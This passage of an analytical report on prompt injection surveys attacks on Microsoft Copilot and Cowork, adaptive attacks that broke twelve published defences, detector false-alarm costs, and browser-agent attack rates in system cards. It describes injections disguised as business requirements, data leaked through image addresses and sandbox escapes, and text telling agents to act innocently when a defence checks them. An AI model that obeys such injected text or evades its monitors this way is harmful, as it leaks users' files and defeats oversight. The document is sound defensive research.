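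Rubrik, a data-security company, also used a document to start its ChatMate attack, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a reposted Japanese news report. Copilot runs code in a sandbox without internet access. Instructions hidden in the document exploited a flaw in the underlying software to escape the sandbox and open a two-way connection to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026, two months after Rubrik reported it, and paid the company $48,000.

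Copilot Cowork, a newer agent within Microsoft 365, carries out longer tasks with the user's permissions. Users can give it skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work, and many people download them from the internet. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that five hostile lines in an 81-line skill could give an attacker access to the user's files. Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asked for permission before sending an email or a Teams message, but it could message the user herself without approval, and those messages could include images from outside sites. The hostile lines made Cowork collect download links that work for anyone who has them, put the links into image addresses, and send the user a message containing the images. When she opened the message, loading the images sent the links to the attacker.

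The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, though that is a small number and all five used the same injection. The company also confirmed that it worked on Claude Opus 4.7, then a leading model, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. PromptArmor published the attack as a risk in the product's design and named no fix. Its *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox, which the company had reported privately. The sandbox blocks network access, but a file-copying service outside it accepted any web address, so an attacker could use the service to bring in commands and send out the results. The commands kept running after the user pressed the stop button. In that case the skill contained a hostile script, so the attacker no longer needed to fool the model once Cowork had run it.

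Cato Networks had meanwhile bought Aim Security, and on 3 December 2026 its researchers, the former Aim team, published three more zero-click leaks under the name ReLeak. They had used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. Copilot refused a direct instruction in an email but followed one presented as a "routine business requirement", as Cato put it in a passage quoted by TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists three exit channels:

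- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Bing fetched the image.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address with the data in it, and a Microsoft background service later visited the address.
- Copilot ran code that got around the network restrictions on its sandbox and sent the data straight to the attacker.

### What the fixes closed

Critics often say that Microsoft's fixes block the ways data gets out but not the ways injected prompts get in. The table lists the evidence, with B for the business product and P for the personal one.

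| Attack | Entry point | Exit channel | Reported | Fixed | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (B) | Email | Image fetched through Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | Reportedly strips images and label-style links from outside content; optional limits on outside messages |
| Reprompt (P) | Clicked link | Copilot's page-fetching tool | August 2025 | January 2026 | Not described |
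| HTML preview (B) | Shared document | Font loaded by the preview | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | Not described |
| CoSnitch (P) | Clicked link; web page for the memory flaw | Copilot's page-fetching tool | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | Server-side patch, not described |
| ChatMate (B) | Document | Code sandbox | February 2026 | April 2026 | Repaired the software under the sandbox |
| SearchLeak (B) | Clicked link | Image fetched through Bing | Date not given | June 2026 | Server-side fix, not described |
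| Cowork messages (B) | Skill file | Images in messages to the user | Published May 2026 | No fix stated | None stated |
| Cowork sandbox (B) | Script in a skill file | File-copying service | 24 June 2026 | 19 August 2026 | Not described |
| ReLeak, images (B) | Email | Image fetched through Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Not described |
| ReLeak, documents (B) | Email | Background service that visits links in files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Not described |
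| ReLeak, code (B) | Email | Code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Not described |

The reporting dates for ReLeak come from Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, which gives one range for all three flaws.

The last column has too little detail to settle the matter, because the public accounts seldom say what Microsoft changed. The attacks that worked afterwards are more informative. In summer 2026 attackers could still send Copilot instructions by email, and the instructions needed much the same disguise as in January 2025. Microsoft had made attacks harder, though. Copilot refused blunt instructions, and when Rehberger retried one of his attacks on the personal product some months later, it consistently blocked the file. Both changes are mitigations, since they depend on recognising hostile text.

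The criticism is weaker for clicked links. Ordinary code controls whether a prompt in a URL runs automatically, so Microsoft can close that entry point by making the user press Enter. It appears to have done this for Copilot Personal, but someone later found the undocumented setting.

Some exit channels did not stay closed either. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. SearchLeak sent data through Bing in 2026, and at least about six weeks after its publication, Cato reported that images could still carry data out through Bing. (TechRadar names Teams as the relay in ReLeak, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico both name Bing.) Microsoft also fixed one escape from the code sandbox in April, and by 20 August Cato had reported another. Each fix seems to have closed a particular route out, sometimes leaving another route open through the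 same service.

### The case for closing exits

Rehberger has criticised Microsoft's defences at length, but he argues that the outgoing channel is the only part of the system that is "realistically enforceable". A browser set to block a site will block it however the attacker words the email. Engineers can check such a rule and rely on it, which they cannot do with a model's resistance to malicious instructions.

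The alternatives also restrict customers more. An assistant that never read outside email would be safe from EchoLeak but of little help to anyone who deals with clients. PromptArmor suggests that administrators block downloads of sensitive files to limit the damage from Cowork. But under that policy, employees can view the files only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel.

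Fixes on Microsoft's own servers also protect every customer at once, and Microsoft fixed several of the later flaws more quickly. The Cowork sandbox flaw took eight weeks to fix and the ReLeak flaws took at most about 16 weeks, although CoSnitch took longer than EchoLeak.

As far as anyone has reported, researchers found these flaws before criminals used them. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* found no reports of active exploitation of SearchLeak, Varonis saw no evidence of it for CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. This counts in favour of Microsoft's practice, but the statements are not equally strong. Microsoft runs the services that relayed the data and could search their records, whereas a security company would know only of cases that came to its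 attention. Customers may be unable to check for themselves because, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory did not appear in the audit log. Attackers have exploited prompt injection in other products, including the coding agent Cline.

### How new features reopen the problem

Microsoft can block only the ways of leaking data that someone has thought of. Its engineers learned from Bing Chat in 2023 that images could leak data, so in 2025 they stripped image tags from the new preview, but the preview could still load fonts, which could also leak data. Late that year Microsoft gave Copilot in its Edge browser a tool for opening web pages, and Rehberger used it to leak a user's stored memories. Cowork then added messages that needed no approval and a file-copying service with internet access. These features are useful, but each team that builds one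 has to notice that it can also send data to outsiders.

Even one route for leaking data can be hard to block everywhere. Microsoft 365 Copilot appears inside Word, Excel, SharePoint and other programs, and Rehberger found that the list of permitted sites differed between them. Some lists included test systems, and some entries seemed to contain the names of individual employees. He concluded that the lists were too loosely managed to be reliable protection. He notes that Google and OpenAI apply a stricter rule, limiting automatic requests to addresses already recorded as public in their search indexes. This would block a new address with a secret added to the end. An attacker can still leak small amounts of data by choosing among known addresses, much as Ayush Paul did with links in Claude. Rehberger did not think Copilot had adopted the stricter rule when he wrote.

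Cato, which sells protection for AI agents, judged that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. It wrote that as Copilot gains ways to act, the "familiar weakness gains more ways out". Gruss told Goldman in 2025 that a lasting fix would need either mandatory controls around every agent or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Some attacks do harm without sending data out of Copilot. In one CoSnitch test, Varonis planted an instruction in Copilot's memory that made it tell the user a known software vulnerability posed no risk. A rule about outgoing requests could not have stopped this, because the false answer stayed inside Copilot.

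## Twelve published defences tested against attackers who adapt

Microsoft's classifiers missed the EchoLeak email because Aim had worded it as a note to a person. Researchers have proposed many other ways to make a model resist injected instructions, or to catch the instructions before the model reads them, and often report that almost no attacks succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all twelve of the defences they tested, with attack success rates above 90% against most of them. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models with this weakness.

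### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The earlier papers mostly used static attacks, whose wording is fixed before the test begins. A common source is AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent with tools such as email, a calendar and Slack. Each test gives the agent an ordinary request and places an injection in something it reads while doing the task. AgentDojo's injections are public, so a defence can score well because its developers prepared it for those injections.

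In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the defended agent responds, rewords the injection and tries again. Image-recognition researchers learned years ago how much adaptive attacks matter, because variants of known attacks kept defeating defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think researchers now test language-model defences less rigorously than image researchers tested theirs a decade ago. Part of the reason is that programs for finding new attacks on text are slow, expensive and often less successful than a skilled person, whereas simple programs reliably find the changes that fool an image classifier. Researchers testing language-model defences therefore reuse old lists of attacks.

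The team used four attack methods, each of which repeatedly proposed injections, scored the results, kept the most promising versions and wrote new ones from them. In the search attack, one language model wrote the new versions and another graded them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. A reinforcement-learning attack also retrained the attacking model during the attack. A gradient attack, which the team used against only one defence, calculated changes from the target model's internal values. The fourth method was a contest for human attackers. For each defence, the team chose the methods it expected to work best and checked the successes by hand.

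An earlier study by Zhan and colleagues had a similar result. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that their adaptive attacks beat eight published defences against indirect injection, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each.

### Prompts that mark untrusted text

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task.

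Both defences still rely on the model to follow the prompt, and an attacker can write text that seems to agree with that prompt. Attackers often presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the harmful action looks like part of carrying out that request. When the defences protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded against each in at least 95% of scenarios. The team saw no difference between the attacks that worked on models with these defences and those that worked on models without them.

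A third prompt-based defence, RPO, is meant to stop users from jailbreaking a model. Its developers used an algorithm to find wording that blocks known attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack beat it 98% of the time.

### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can also use examples of injections to train the model to ignore them. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved tokens and trains the model to follow only the instructions outside the data. MetaSecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that disregard instructions in the data. Circuit Breakers uses a similar approach against jailbreaks.

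The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack beat both StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. Against StruQ, it usually imitated a message from the system's developer. Nasr and colleagues blame training on fixed sets of examples, which teaches a model to resist those attacks and little else. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found a smaller but still serious failure in MetaSecAlign's predecessor, SecAlign, which leaked a planted secret in 32.5% of trials when tested on an agent with tools.

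Training a model on attacks generated by an adaptive attacker can also fail. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added such attacks to a small model's training data. The attacking program had found a few formulations that worked and kept varying them. The model learned to resist those, but its failure rate on an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

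### Detectors that filter what the model reads

Detectors, such as Microsoft's classifiers for Copilot, block text that they classify as hostile. Companies can add one without changing the model, which appeals to firms that rent their models from others. The team tested four detectors: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Google does not disclose how Model Armor works, but the other three are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks.

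The injections that got through read like routine office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires some small task whenever a meeting moves. A detector strict enough to block such notes would also block many genuine ones. The search attack also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which showed whether a new wording was closer to passing. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of the detectors and in 71% against PIGuard, and combining several detectors did not stop it.

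### Checks that depend on a secret

Data Sentinel tests a document before the agent uses it. It gives a model a secret word and asks the model to repeat the word while ignoring the document. If the model fails to repeat it, the model has probably followed instructions in the document instead. The reinforcement-learning attack found text that passed this check and still changed the agent's task. In one case, the text presented a request to judge a message's mood as part of deciding whether the message was spam.

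MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. A call to send money should appear in both runs only if an instruction in the tool results caused it. The attackers responded with instructions that told the agent to behave innocently if its task was to summarise. Against MELON on the Llama 3.3 model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

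The table shows results for the eight defences that the team attacked with the search method on AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign is a model, and the other seven defences protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack rate is the share of test scenarios in which an injection worked. For the search attack, a scenario counts if at least one try worked. The median number of tries excludes scenarios where none did.

| Defence | One fixed attack | Search attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
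|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The results depend heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but the search attack beat it in 75% of them. Any defence tested on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack alone would therefore have appeared perfect, even if it did nothing. GPT-5 Mini was also harder to break than the other models, with the search attack's success rate ranging from 47% to 81% depending on the defence. The team expects a larger budget would raise those rates but did not test this.

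### The human contest

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. More than 500 people entered, and together they beat every challenge. Contestants submitted injections and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place.

The search attack and the contest had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people might attempt a scenario on which the search attack ran only once. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

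Most individual submissions failed. With MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model, and the rate for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Some other defences showed no such benefit. For example, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. PromptGuard may not have caused the increase, since different people may have attacked the two versions, or the same people may have improved with practice.

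### What false alarms cost

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents a month, and 100 of them contain an injection. The detector catches 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 99 attacks and misses one, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At two minutes each, checking the alarms would take analysts about 337 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees.

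The company could instead have the detector block flagged documents automatically. But an agent often reads many documents for one task. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, about 18% of tasks that involve 20 harmless documents will lose at least one.

The measured losses are larger. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a detector, but only 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested the detector that comes with AgentDojo on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Task completion fell from 83% to 41%. On τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks, the detector stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 52% to 7%.

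A team in this position has good reason to loosen the filter. Employees complain as soon as the agent fails to read a customer's invoice, but nobody may notice a missed injection for months. In the invented company, a looser setting might reduce wrongly flagged documents to 0.1%, or about 1,000 a month, but catch only 80 of the 100 attacks. The filter would still raise more than 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. The team could also exempt trusted sources, such as existing customers, but an attacker who takes over a customer's mailbox would then bypass the filter.

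Loosening a filter also makes an adaptive attacker's job easier. PIGuard held up best of the four detectors, but Nasr and colleagues doubt it would hold up as well at a setting companies would accept. The 99% in the example is an average over the attacks used to test the detector, but an attacker who can keep rewording needs only one version that the detector misses.

### How realistic the attackers were

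Attackers in the study had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. The programs could make hundreds of attempts, some saw a detector's confidence score, and some knew the defence's design. The team deliberately assumed plentiful computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard that would be. In a real company, a run of strange emails might alert someone long before the 46th attempt.

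Attackers can avoid some of this risk by practising on their own accounts. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent, attack it until an email works and then send that email to a victim. Keeping the defence secret also helped less than one might expect. The contestants did not know which defences they faced, and MELON failed 76% of the time against a program given no information about it. Seeing the agent's reasoning seems to give attackers only a modest advantage too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Gemini model resisted 61% of attacks when the attacker could see its reasoning and 73% when the attacker could not.

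A defence that eventually fails can still be worth having. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, and the search attack failed in 29% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful because they stop unsophisticated attackers. Since a detector only mitigates the risk, a company that installs one still has to decide what the agent may do when an injection gets through.

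Rewording an attack also takes little effort. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o to summarise web pages while it held a secret token. It refused every plainly worded attempt to get the token, but when they presented the leak as a technical requirement, such as a signature that the request needed, some wordings worked every time. They calculated that an attacker who tried three hand-written versions of this attack would succeed about 96% of the time. A separate detector caught all the reworded attacks without a false alarm, but the researchers had written them to get past GPT-4o, not the detector.

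### Newer defences that claim to hold

In June 2026, He and colleagues published one of the strongest claims. They argue that earlier defences fail because they judge whether the text an agent reads looks or behaves like an injection. The attacker can rewrite that text but cannot change the user's request. Their method, RETA, trains the model to check before each action whether the action follows from the request. It also trains the model on attacks from a program rewarded for finding new strategies, so that the program doesn't keep repeating one that works.

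RETA faced six kinds of adaptive attack, and none succeeded more than 10% of the time. Their success rates averaged 2.92% on one small model and 3.75% on another. The researchers tested each model on 40 cases, so one more success would raise the rate for one kind of attack by 2.5 percentage points. They chose these cases because they were vulnerable, which makes the test harder for RETA. This choice also probably exaggerates the difference they found between fixed and adaptive attacks on seven earlier defences, because the fixed attacks ran on a broader set of 420 cases. RETA's rule also works poorly for some requests, such as carrying out the instructions in a document, because the agent can't work out the right actions from the request alone.

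*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to MELON's. When a tool returns a document, AgentSentry reruns the agent's next decision with any instructions removed from the document. If the planned action disappears, it probably came from the document, and the agent continues with the cleaned version. No attack succeeded in the main AgentDojo tests, and the paper also covers adaptive attacks. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases, equivalent to two to five of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks.

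No other team appears to have published a test of either defence. That matters because outside tests have shown defences to be weaker than first reported. A research defence called PromptArmor, which shares its name with the security company, had a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues raised it to 75.5% on the benchmark's Slack tasks, mostly with templates that disguised the injection as trusted information. Their own defence, which uses a language model to remove the suspicious parts of whatever a tool returns, had a rate of 0% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. When they attacked it in the same way, the rate rose to 30%.

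Other papers claim less or rest on narrower tests. *MINE* (2026) describes its method as the only usable defence under an adaptive attack, but its authors designed that attack, which tries only one way of getting past their filter. *RAISED* (2026) reports an adaptive attack that got no useful feedback and so could not improve. The paper does not count that attack's failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claim to static attacks.

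Checks in ordinary code have done better in some tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually let secrets leak, but a filter in the application's code that checked each answer before the user saw it let none through in 15,000 attacks. Such filters can miss a secret that the model has disguised. Rahman and Kim built one that decoded several common encodings, but an encoding they had left out got past it every time. Blocking all but approved destinations stopped every leak in their tests, though it also blocks legitimate requests to other sites. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), nobody knew in June 2026 whether larger designs such as CaMeL would withstand strong adaptive attacks.

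Both models and attackers have improved since 2025. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in November 2026 that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They also built a new attack in which 16 AI agents worked in teams, shared notes and made up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents tried to make the target model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in all 100 scenarios when three weaker Gemini models ran the attack with 150 attempts per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon also ran the attack, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after 320.

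These numbers may overstate the danger to users. The actions tested were harmless, and a model might have refused obviously damaging ones. Google's other defences were also switched off. In a smaller test with those defences on, the new method still succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with at most 25 attempts in each.

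## Browser agents: what the published attack rates measure

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and fills in forms for its user, often on sites where the user is already logged in. OpenAI released one in October 2025 as part of its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Anthropic offers one as a Chrome extension, and its work agent, Claude Cowork, can also use a browser. Both companies released these products knowing that some injections would succeed. Anthropic publishes the rates at which injections succeed in its own tests, and one of those rates reached zero in July 2026.

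### OpenAI's automated attacker

Fortune (2025) listed several safeguards that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described when Atlas launched. In "logged out mode" the agent worked without the user's accounts, and "Watch Mode" helped keep users attentive while the agent was on sensitive sites. OpenAI had also built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Within days of the launch, people were posting successful injections on social media. One user hid copy commands behind the buttons on a web page, so an agent that clicked a button could leave the attacker's text on the user's clipboard.

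In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*). OpenAI had just replaced the model in Atlas because its own automated red-teaming, in which one AI system searches for ways to attack another, had found a new class of attacks.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds, to train an attacker, a language model that writes injections. The attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, which returns the browser agent's predicted reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft, and repeats the process several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI chose this method partly because many harmful tasks take many steps, and the attacker gets no signal of success or failure until the end.

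The attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. OpenAI expects this access to help it find attacks before criminals do. The advantage may be modest, as it was in Kurakin and colleagues' tests on a Gemini model.

In OpenAI's demonstration, an automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter. According to OpenAI, earlier automated tools mostly made an agent produce a particular phrase or a single wrong tool call, whereas this attacker can lead an agent through tens or hundreds of harmful steps. It also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers and outside reports had missed.

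OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on successful attacks and uses records of them to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. After the December update, the agent detected the resignation email and warned the user. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

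Atlas lasted less than a year. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as its last day in a support notice. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026), the company was moving the browser's agent into the ChatGPT desktop app, so the risk of prompt injection remained.

### The rates in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic released a new version of its Chrome extension alongside Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In its post about the release, Anthropic described an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Its attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with the new version's improved ones. The original safeguards therefore made little difference to this model, and some attacks still succeeded against the new version.

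Developers publish more detailed results in system cards, which describe tests of a new model's abilities and safety. For the July 2026 Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic used a different browser test, with 129 scenarios and attacks by professional red-teamers. A program checked whether each injection had achieved its goal. Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, first without safeguards and then in auto mode, where probes flag text in tool results that looks like an injection and a classifier blocks dangerous actions before the harness runs them.

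The table lists results from that card for models that reason at length before acting.

| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | None | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | Auto mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
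| Sonnet 5 | Browser | 10 | None | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | Browser | 10 | None | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Controlling a computer screen | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Controlling a computer screen | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

The rates in this table aren't comparable with the November 2025 results, because the two tests used different attacks and environments. The unprotected rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in the November test and 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8 in this one, but the rise may come entirely from the harder test. Comparisons within a single test are informative, and they show a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

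The browser results also leave out a set-up that customers use, Cowork with auto mode off. Anthropic tested the browser agent only with no safeguards or with auto mode. Cowork runs the probes even when auto mode is off, so that set-up has more protection than the first and less than the second. The table also has no column for legitimate actions that auto mode blocked, although false alarms were the main drawback of the detectors in the earlier tests.

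OpenAI has published less. VentureBeat reports that the system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. This figure isn't comparable to the 3.7% rate for Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards, because OpenAI's test used known attacks on one kind of tool and Anthropic's used other attacks in a browser.

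Even cards from the same company can describe different systems. Anthropic's September 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.1 included a product feature that can pass a blocked request to the older Opus 4.8, so part of the result may depend on how Opus 4.8 handles an injection. Anthropic's earlier unprotected tests of Opus 5 involved only that model.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time sounds like a minor danger, but an attacker can try it more than once. If every attempt has a 1% chance and no attempt affects another, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The attacker then has a 63% chance of at least one success:

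1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent in this way. In a test with 100 scenarios, an injection might always work in one and never work in the other 99. The average success rate would be 1%, but 100 attempts in each scenario would produce a success in only one of them. If the injection instead had an independent 1% chance of working on each attempt in every scenario, the average would be the same, but it would succeed at least once in about 63 scenarios.

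In Anthropic's results, the successful attacks were concentrated in a few scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.70% of the browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. If that rate had applied equally to every scenario, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one success in about 40 of the 129. Only 11 had any, so attacks in those 11 must have succeeded more than 40% of the time on average. When Opus 5 controlled a computer screen, all the successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from a single scenario. A user whose work resembled that scenario would face a success rate of about 7.5% per attempt, which the overall average of 0.54% greatly understates.

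The simple formula also overestimates the success of repeated attacks in another set of results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, 38% of attacks would succeed within ten tries and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

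An attacker can also learn from failed attempts and change the injection. The chance of success then rises with each attempt, so a rate for first attempts understates the risk. Which effect is larger depends on the attacker. A program that resubmits small variations of one idea will soon stop making progress, but a person who notices why an email failed may succeed on the second try.

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer screen. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-screen test. If Opus 4.6 was also tested on 14 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed in three of them without safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance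 of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario within a few dozen tries.

None of this matters much to an attacker who doesn't care which users fall victim. Anthropic points out that one injection on a public web page can reach any agent that reads the page. If 100,000 agents read it and the injection works on 0.1% of them, the attacker can expect about 100 victims. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent.

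### What zero successes can show

Opus 5's result in auto mode got the most attention. The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Boris Cherny of Anthropic made a more modest claim in a comment reposted by Willison (2026), calling Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet".

A test can record no successful attacks even when the attack sometimes works. Suppose an injection has a true success rate of 1% and a tester runs 300 independent trials. The chance that every trial fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of trials.

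Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in all. In the unprotected results, attempts in the same scenario tended to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count each scenario as one trial than to treat every attempt as independent. This raises the upper limit on the attack success rate from about 0.23% of attempts to about 2.3% of scenarios. If Anthropic had drawn its scenarios at random from a larger collection, up to 2.3% of that collection might still be breakable within ten attempts.

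The calculation accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but attackers try to make theirs different. With 6,000 failed emails in Irarrázaval's contest, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.05% per email, but only for the kinds of email that contestants thought to send.

In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark as the only known one with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in this claim. If the claim is correct, though, every other known benchmark would have given the model a perfect score while a working attack existed.

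For the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker had adapted to earlier models, and Anthropic then used it against Opus 5 in the same 40 scenarios. In earlier cards, Anthropic had also reported a live bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly, which is a closer test of what a determined attacker could do. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being prepared when the Opus 5 card came out.

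Two results on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) show how much the choice of attacks can matter. Both are for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic recommends for browser use, among other tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had been trained against previous Claude models, succeeded in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts on tasks that involved controlling a computer. On a separate benchmark of attacks written by people, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on such tasks was 24.4%. At a rate of one in 1,000, that chance would be at most about 1.5%. The two tests also used different scenarios, but a customer who saw only the first result would think the model far safer than the second suggests.

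### Why an ordinary team cannot easily check

A company that wants to use a browser agent could run its own tests, but it would have trouble interpreting the results. Programmers normally test software by giving it a fixed input and checking the output, and a repair that works once will work again. An agent may ignore an injection on one run and follow it on the next, so one clean run is weak evidence that the agent is safe. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester has to run it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed.

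Small improvements take far more runs to detect. Suppose a vendor's update cuts an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level, a team would need about 4,700 independent runs before the update and as many after it. Few businesses will run that many tests for every attack wording they worry about.

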